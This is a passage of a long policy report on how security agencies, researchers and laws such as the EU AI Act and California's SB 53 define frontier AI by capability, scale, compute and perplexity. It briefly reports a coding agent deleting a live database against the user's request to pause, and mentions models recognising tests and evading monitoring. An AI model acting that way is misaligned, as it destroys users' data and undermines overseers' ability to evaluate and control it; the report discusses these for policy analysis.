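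Tallam's definition has the opposite problem of being too broad. It covers the most advanced systems, distinguished by "their autonomy, generative power, and sophisticated decision-making", and adds other characteristics, including training on internet-scale data and the ability to apply learning from one field to another. Its examples include AlphaFold and programs that monitor network traffic for anomalies. AlphaFold was not trained on internet-scale text and images, and it cannot apply what it learned to other tasks such as translation or coding. AlphaFold is therefore not frontier AI if a system needs all of the characteristics, but if one is enough, an automated trading program also qualifies because it is autonomous.

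Autonomy is also hard to group with training data, because a model's training data is fixed once it has been trained, while its autonomy depends largely on what users connect it to. The same model has very little autonomy in a chat window and a great deal with a command line, a password and permission to run all night.

### The World Internet Conference's definition

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, gives one of the newest definitions and the most inclusive one that still has some structure. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the report is largely the work of Chinese institutions. Its writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed, as did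 foreign bodies such as the British Standards Institution, and one of the three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. The report does not represent any country's position, including China's.

The paper defines frontier AI as models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents, multi-agent systems and embodied systems (such as robots) that people build on them. It bases the definition on capability, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". It describes these systems as typically built around a foundation model trained with a lot of data and computing power, but a model could qualify without training on that scale.

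Unusually, the authors write that the boundary moves with technical progress and also with "deployment conditions, including tools, permissions and operating environments". Permissions matter because an agent with enough access can do damage without great skill. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, to which it had access, although the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. The World Internet Conference concludes more generally that risk does not depend on model size alone.

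Its definition handles some hard cases well. A specialised exploit-finding model that leads its field is frontier AI, and so is an agent built on Mythos. Two other cases are harder to classify. The first is the spam filter. Every specialised domain has a leading model, however modest, so the best spam filter would count as frontier AI. The paper also says that frontier AI may give rise to major risks. Treated as a condition, this would exclude the spam filter, but it reads more like a description. The second case is a mid-tier model in an excellent harness. The definition covers agents built on "such models", meaning those at the frontier, which excludes this one, but the remark about tools and permissions suggests that it belongs. A security agency that adopted the definition would have to choose between the two readings, and if ASD is right about harnesses, the choice would affect a large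 share of the tools that attackers can get.

Security vendors also publish glossary pages, which are marketing. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Frontier AI?* mentions "massive parameters" but also calls frontier AI "more than a model". CyberSaint's *What is Frontier AI?* excludes a language model fine-tuned for a compliance task, and the same passage then promotes the different technology in the company's own product.

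| Community | Unit | Criterion | Can a specialised model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British agency (NCSC) | System | Matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems on a wide variety of tasks | No |
| Agencies in New Zealand, Canada and Singapore (NCSC-NZ, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CSA Singapore) | Model | Most advanced, and for Canada and Singapore also most recent | Not stated |
| Australian guidance for boards (ASD and AICD) | Model | Typical abilities, plus training "at scale" | Not stated, though a coding model could fit |
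| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, joint statement | Model | None given | Not stated |
| Researchers who include systems (Guo and colleagues) | Model, agent or hybrid system | "Advanced", with no threshold | Not stated |
| Researchers who separate general from specialised models (*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, *Hephaestus*) | Model | Leading general models; in *Hephaestus*, those with strong hacking ability | No, these are "vertical" models |
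| Definition by autonomy and scale (Tallam) | Model or system | Autonomy, generative power, internet-scale training and other traits | Yes, judging by the examples |
| Mainly Chinese institutions (World Internet Conference) | Model, agent, multi-agent or embodied system | Frontier of capability in a general or specialised domain | Yes |

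## Why define it by the scale of its training data and by its generality?

Security agencies rarely mention scale in their definitions, but other security writers often describe frontier AI as models that are trained on enormous datasets and can do almost any task. They reason that a model trained on more data predicts text better, by an amount developers can estimate in advance. A model that predicts all kinds of text well learns many skills at once, including those hackers use.

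### How more data lowers prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how developers score the predictions. The model reads the first three words and gives every token a probability of coming next. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", so a probability of 0.5 means an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 means 2.30. The loss is the average error over all the tokens in a text.

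In 2017 researchers at Baidu reported that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls in a regular way as training data grows. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish found the same pattern in language models across a wide range of sizes. If the model was large enough to make use of the data, each doubling of the data cut the loss by about 6%, so each improvement took twice as much data as the one before. These regularities, called scaling laws, let a developer train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict before paying to train it.

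DeepMind's researchers put data and parameters into one formula in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. If a developer keeps adding data to a model of fixed size, only the last term shrinks, and the loss can't fall below E + A/N^α. More data therefore can't fully make up for a small model's size.

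### From predicting text to attacking computers

Broad training data includes source code, manuals and security writing, such as reports that describe a vulnerability alongside its patch. To predict the next line of a program well, a model needs some grasp of what the program does. For example, careful programmers check a message's length before copying it into a fixed amount of memory, so a model that has read a lot of such code will give that check a high probability. If the check is missing, the code differs from what the model predicts, which is a clue to a possible flaw. The 27-year-old OpenBSD vulnerability was also a missing check, although a much subtler one.

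A model can learn other skills from other parts of the data. Manuals explain how to use command-line tools, accounts of past attacks describe the steps in order, and ordinary correspondence shows how people persuade each other. An intruder may need all of these skills. A general model can, to some extent, both write a convincing email to an employee and read the code of a web server, whereas a conventional vulnerability scanner can't write the email and a program that only generates spam can't read the code. The general model can also use what it learns from one task in the next.

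Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general improvements rather than to explicit training for hacking, which fits this reasoning. That is better evidence for generality than for the size of the training data. After pre-training alone, a model mostly continues text, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists writing code and solving science problems among the things that reinforcement learning teaches it. Raschka similarly says that pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it.

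### Why rules count operations and not tokens

A rule of thumb combines data and parameters into a single measure of scale:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each parameter. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the prediction, which adds 4 more operations. The formula leaves out smaller calculations, such as comparing tokens with one another in a long text. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters.

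A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same tokens takes 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one seventieth as much. The two models are equal in scale if measured by data alone, but the formula for loss predicts that the larger one will be clearly better. This is the main reason rules, including the European Union's, count compute. Compute is also easier to check from outside than a token count, because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

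Compute is also an incomplete measure, because models trained with similar amounts of it can differ in capability. The larger model in the example has the dimensions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022 to test how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla did better on most tests with roughly the same compute, because DeepMind divided that compute better between parameters and data.

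### Advantages over a test of dangerous abilities

A definition by scale can apply from the first day of training, because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Testing each model for hacking ability is the obvious alternative, but it can't begin until there is a model to test. That delay matters if the model might be stolen during training, or if the company wants to use it internally as soon as it is ready.

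Scaling laws also predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects more transformative capabilities as loss falls further, but says he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's past models that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (comment reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

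Part of the surprise arises because a modest improvement at each step of an intrusion can greatly raise the chance of completing all of them. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time. It completes all ten about 11% of the time, so a tester who makes only a few attempts could easily see nothing but failures. If the next model completes each step 95% of the time, it completes the whole intrusion in about 60% of attempts.

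A test can also underestimate an ability that a model already has. Testers may use poor prompts, give the model too few tools or meet refusals that an attacker would get around. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an earlier Anthropic model, inferred that the British government's testers had received only shallow access to it. The post argued that such testers might miss dangerous capabilities that users, with much more time and better techniques, later find. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Models have also recently become better at recognising tests. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase, which would make a poor result harder to interpret.

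Generality helps with the same problem because officials can use it to identify which systems might gain unexpected abilities, without first having to name the dangerous ones. A model that can already read code, use tools and follow a plan might start finding flaws in web browsers after an update that wasn't meant to improve its security skills, while a chess program is unlikely to.

These are good reasons to use scale and generality to choose which models to examine, but weaker reasons to treat every large, general model as dangerous or every small one as safe.

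### What the size of the training data leaves out

The most basic difficulty is that outsiders seldom know the figures. Developers rarely publish how much data they used, and McCandlish has said that the leading companies usually keep their compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) describes a limited disclosure he made about Anthropic's compute on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.

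This disclosure doesn't settle whether Mythos used more than 10^26 FLOP. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so Mythos could be an exception. If it was, the model that alarmed security agencies may also have been one of the largest, and a definition based on compute would have correctly included it.

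Synthetic data makes token counts harder to interpret, and "internet-scale" doesn't describe it well. Developers now use models to write or reword training text, as Moonshot AI did for part of Kimi K2's data. Ten rewordings of an encyclopedia article add ten articles' worth of tokens but hardly any new facts, though they can still help by presenting the same facts in different words. A model can also write solutions to programming problems, and a program can discard the ones that fail to run. This may leave a small dataset that is more useful for training than a larger one from the web.

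Post-training is a larger omission. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that governments were basing their laws on the assumption that more pre-training leads to more advanced AI. Caputo saw growing evidence that gains from pre-training might be stalling, and companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Pre-training progress has since sped up. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

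Caputo's other concern was well founded. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which fits Mowshowitz's account, though the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

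Training figures also exclude the compute a model uses to reason at length. A trained model performs only 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 7 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is still 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. An attacker with money can buy more reasoning or more attempts without any change to the model.

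These objections don't apply to generality, which anyone with access to a model can check by giving it different kinds of work. But generality has become common. Models small enough to run on a laptop can translate, summarise and write code, so generality distinguishes Mythos from a chess program but not from a weak chatbot.

### Perplexity as a measure of the frontier

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring a model by how well it predicts text at the end of pre-training, rather than by what goes into it or what the finished product can do. This measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki made the proposal on 22 November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed it in an essay on 30 November, calling perplexity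 the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, and the later models gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 50%. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the rate that Cotra and Denain estimate for 2022 to 2025, but it takes less than five months at the 2026 rate.

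Perplexity avoids some of the problems with counting compute. If a company finds an algorithm that gets the same result from half the operations, the compute figure halves but the model's perplexity stays the same. Lower loss has also accompanied progress in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One improvement he had in mind was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The essay of 30 November did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

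Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to a limit based on it. His strongest evidence was that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

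Kaplan also thought that companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed as strong. Even honest companies would have a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because it can lead models away from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

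Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much progress a limit would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they do, and nobody has yet seen how companies would act under a cap. They might well put more into post-training, and the cap would then slow them less.

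Comparing companies is harder still, because Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code. They also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models both give the word "firewall" a 25% chance. The first treats it as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The second splits it into "fire" and "wall" and gives each part a 50% chance, so its average loss per token is 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the second model's loss is half the first's. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would appear closer to any limit.

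Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but the companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if scores from different companies can't be compared at first, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most. That is reasonable for pacing a single company's progress, but defining frontier AI requires comparing companies to see whose models are ahead.

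*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, even when both are tested on the same text. A single confident mistake can raise a model's perplexity sharply. Suppose two models each make ten predictions, and each prediction is a choice between two tokens. The first model gives the right token a 60% chance eight times and a 40% chance twice, so it is right eight times with an average loss of 0.59. The second gives the right token a 90% chance nine times and a 0.1% chance once. It is right nine times, but its average loss is 0.79, most of it from the one mistake.

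Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. These additions would catch a model like o3, which perplexity alone would have missed. But they depend on testing a model after training, so they can miss abilities in the same ways as other tests, and none measures hacking specifically.

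## How do laws turn scale into a number?

Legislators measure a model's scale by the compute used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), but they have set different thresholds. The European Union applies its strictest rules for AI models above 10^25 FLOP, while California's law starts at 10^26, ten times higher. Both thresholds are proxies for abilities that officials had no agreed way to measure.

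### The European Union's two thresholds

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the first question is whether a model is general-purpose, meaning that it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers can't easily check a model against that definition, so in July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, added a rule of thumb in its guidelines on the Act (European Commission, 2025). A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute.

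The guidelines' examples show how rough this threshold is. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but comes out just above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

A model's actual generality overrides the compute threshold in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and one trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. By the same reasoning, a model that could only find exploits would presumably fall outside the rules, however good it was at finding them.

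Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have only documentation and copyright duties, none of which concerns hacking. The duties that might help against hacking apply only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the 10^25 threshold helps identify.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition is relative, and very close to the one in the British government's discussion paper of October 2023. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The amendments did not change that figure.

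European law has a fixed compute threshold but no fixed capability threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities".

### Getting out above the line and in below it

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines tell developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so they can notify the Commission long before there is a model to test.

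The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts from smaller models, to show that the model will not be among the most advanced. The developer must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exception, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. If a model can write exploits but usually refuses to, the refusals would therefore not support the developer's case.

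The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. Article 52 doesn't automatically remove a model from scope when better ones are released later, whereas under the Seoul wording a dangerous model could drop out just because others had overtaken it.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which begin with parameters, data and compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

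Designation matters because, for now, only training compute determines whether the developer of a new model must notify the Commission. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and it turns out better than every other model. It has high-impact capabilities by definition, but its compute is too low to require notification, so the Commission has to discover the model itself. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had de-prioritised further rules on the designation criteria for the year in an internal document. The Commission can designate models without those rules, but developers just below the threshold have little idea when it would do so.

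### What developers have to count

Take a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training takes

6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is six times the European threshold and 60% of California's. The developer would pass the European threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and California's after about 16.7 trillion.

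The calculation assumes that every parameter is active for every token. Kimi K2 also has a trillion parameters, but it activates so few of them at a time that its pre-training took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. A model's total parameter count is therefore not enough to tell which laws apply to it.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware use. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^26 in nearly eight months, while 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 in a little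 over three weeks.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The European figure is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning and other training after the main run. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 solutions to a programming problem and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

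Some other compute is exempt, such as failed experiments, safety tests and the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The most important exemption is for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "parent". The developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the parent. A company could train a parent with 10^26 FLOP and a student with 10^24, and the student would be well below the threshold even if it learned much of the parent's skill.

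The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below the threshold. This is tolerable because crossing the threshold only creates a presumption, but it would be more of a problem if the threshold were conclusive.

The rules for companies that modify someone else's model are looser. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), such a company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the trillion-parameter model above, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to write exploits would normally take far less, so a firm could greatly change what the model does for attackers without taking on those duties.

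### The American line at 10^26

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much compute when the order was issued, so the threshold was meant for future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

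The order took some account of hacking when it defined a model, which compute-based rules are usually said not to do. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", a definition that covered models that performed at a high level, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as automatically discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities. But the order left officials to decide which models had to be reported, and until they did, the 10^26 figure applied.

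California then took over the number. Its Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, uses the same figure as the revoked order, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), begins with a definition of a foundation model, which has to meet three conditions:

- "Trained on a broad data set"
- "Designed for generality of output"
- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"

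This definition of a foundation model is close to how security writers describe frontier AI, but it gives no size for the "broad data set" and doesn't require more than one kind of data, so a small chatbot would qualify. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if it is trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations stops a developer from escaping the law by using a different kind of arithmetic.

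The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be outside the law at first, but would come under it if the developer added 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. A company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is not a "frontier developer", because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

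California also has a revenue test. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on their assessments. A developer with less revenue that trains an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents.

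New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts California's compute threshold and revenue test. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described bills under consideration in Illinois and New York in mid-2025 that would have required annual third-party audits. California requires a large developer only to explain how it uses outside assessors.

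| Rule | Compute threshold | Effect of crossing it | A model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | An indication, which the model's actual generality can override | In scope |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | A presumption the developer can rebut, with designation possible below the line | In scope unless rebutted |
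| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Out of scope |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Automatic coverage, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Out of scope |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Duties on large developers, using the same revenue test | Out of scope |

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, but far fewer had reached 10^26. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, plots Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025 against California's threshold and labels models such as GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Developers seldom confirm these outside estimates.

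If Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models counted compute as California's law does, most of them were not frontier models under that law, including some that had advanced the frontier. They were very probably above the European threshold, though there is some doubt because Anthropic described the compute for many of them as "considerably less" than 10^26 operations.

### What the laws do about hacking

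Neither EU nor California law defines the models it covers by hacking ability. European officials could consider it, since Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets them use benchmarks to assess capabilities, but the Act contains no specific hacking test or score. Cyber risk appears mainly in the duties developers have once their models are covered.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must include cyber offence among the risks they assess. These duties address both the use of a model to attack others and the theft of the model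 itself.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the rules exempt in-house models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. This is sensible for security because a developer may use its most capable hacking model internally for months before anyone else sees it.

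California's approach is narrower. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers a cyberattack only if a frontier model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The incident must also contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack in which a criminal used a model to write exploits but chose each target personally would fall outside the cyberattack clause. A fully automated attack that closed one hospital for a week would also be excluded unless it met one of the harm thresholds.

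The law requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. But if someone steals the weights, the developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury, or harm covered by another part of the definition. This threshold is strange, because security agencies would want to know about the theft long before the stolen model injured someone.

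### The case for counting operations

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is still that a developer knows the amount of compute before training, whereas a model's effects on society become visible only after release. Bommasani and colleagues also compare possible thresholds by how easily people can agree on the measurement and whether outsiders can check it.

Compute is fairly easy to measure and verify. Developers can calculate it using established methods, and data centre operators could help to verify their figures. Outsiders can rarely check the size of a dataset, which is a serious objection to a legal definition of frontier AI based on "internet-scale" data, even if the phrase is useful as a description.

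Outside verification is possible in principle but still uncommon. The developer does the first calculation under both the European and Californian rules. Bommasani and colleagues warn that many companies may decide they are not covered, citing an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide this for themselves. The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues offers one remedy, which is to give auditors confidential access to a company's training processes and its records of how it allocates compute.

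### What the number misses

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds "should not be used alone", partly because compute has limited power to predict risk when it doesn't reflect how a model reaches the public. Suppose two models each used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and are equally good at finding exploits, but one developer checks its customers and watches for misuse while the other lets anyone download the weights. The second model is much more useful to a criminal.

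The report also raises the familiar problems of better algorithms and compute spent on reasoning after training. It adds that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and that distillation and synthetic data make compute hard to count, as the Commission's long list of inclusions and exemptions shows.

The California Report's list of notable frontier models in March 2025 includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the state's law, passed three months after the report, almost certainly leaves out. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters. A model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That is more than 14 times the largest token count in the Commission's examples, and QwQ-32B is very unlikely to have come anywhere near it.

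The revenue test in SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with the advice of Bommasani and colleagues. They warn against general thresholds based on company size because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can develop influential and risky models. A California Assembly analysis nevertheless describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement their report's recommendations. In the law's defence, the revenue test doesn't exempt small frontier developers altogether, and a start-up would find it harder than Google to produce risk assessments every few months. But a powerful model is just as useful to an attacker when its developer has little revenue.

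### Filters, updates and designation

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this. They say the number only has to pick out models worth examining, not identify the dangerous ones. Bommasani and colleagues think a threshold may work best as an easy first filter. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold or look at how people use them.

A filter of this kind should be set low, because testing can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses never gets tested. The European threshold fits this role better than California's because it is ten times lower and a developer can argue that its model should not be covered. California has no second stage, so its law covers a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP but not one trained with 9.9 × 10^25, regardless of what either can do. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature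 acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Legislators can also update the figure. The European Commission can change its threshold through secondary legislation, without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027, but it only makes recommendations to the legislature.

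Whether an update should raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's aim. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models should raise it as more companies pass it, while a law meant to cover every model with a certain ability to do harm should lower it, because better algorithms deliver that ability with less compute. California's review is supposed to keep the definition "at the frontier", which suggests a higher number. The AI Act's preamble gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for adjusting its threshold, which suggests a lower one, but the threshold is also meant to reflect the state of the art. The case for lowering it is stronger for a hospital trying to keep intruders out, because improvements in the best models don't make the hospital's old software any safer.

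Designation covers individual models that the compute threshold misses, and it is the most useful of these three replies for cybersecurity. The Commission could examine a model that used little compute but had unusual autonomy and access to powerful tools. However, the model must be general-purpose and have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a specialised exploit finder would probably not qualify. Designation also takes away some of the predictability that made compute attractive to developers.

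Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a threshold should match the purpose of the rule. One of their examples is a score on benchmarks that involve identifying software vulnerabilities. A law meant to prevent cyberattacks could use such a score directly, but regulators would first have to agree on which tests to trust.

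## Does scale predict what a model can do in cybersecurity?

The British and American governments, along with several companies and research groups, test how well AI models can hack. Their 2026 results are the best public evidence on whether larger, more general models are better at hacking, but this evidence is indirect. A clean experiment would train models on different amounts of data, give them all the same tools and budget, and compare their scores. Outsiders can't do this with the leading models, because the companies that make them rarely publish what went into them. Instead, outsiders have to compare pairs of results that differ in one respect and work out whether the difference came from the model, the software around it, or the computing power it used while it worked.

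### The length of task a model can finish

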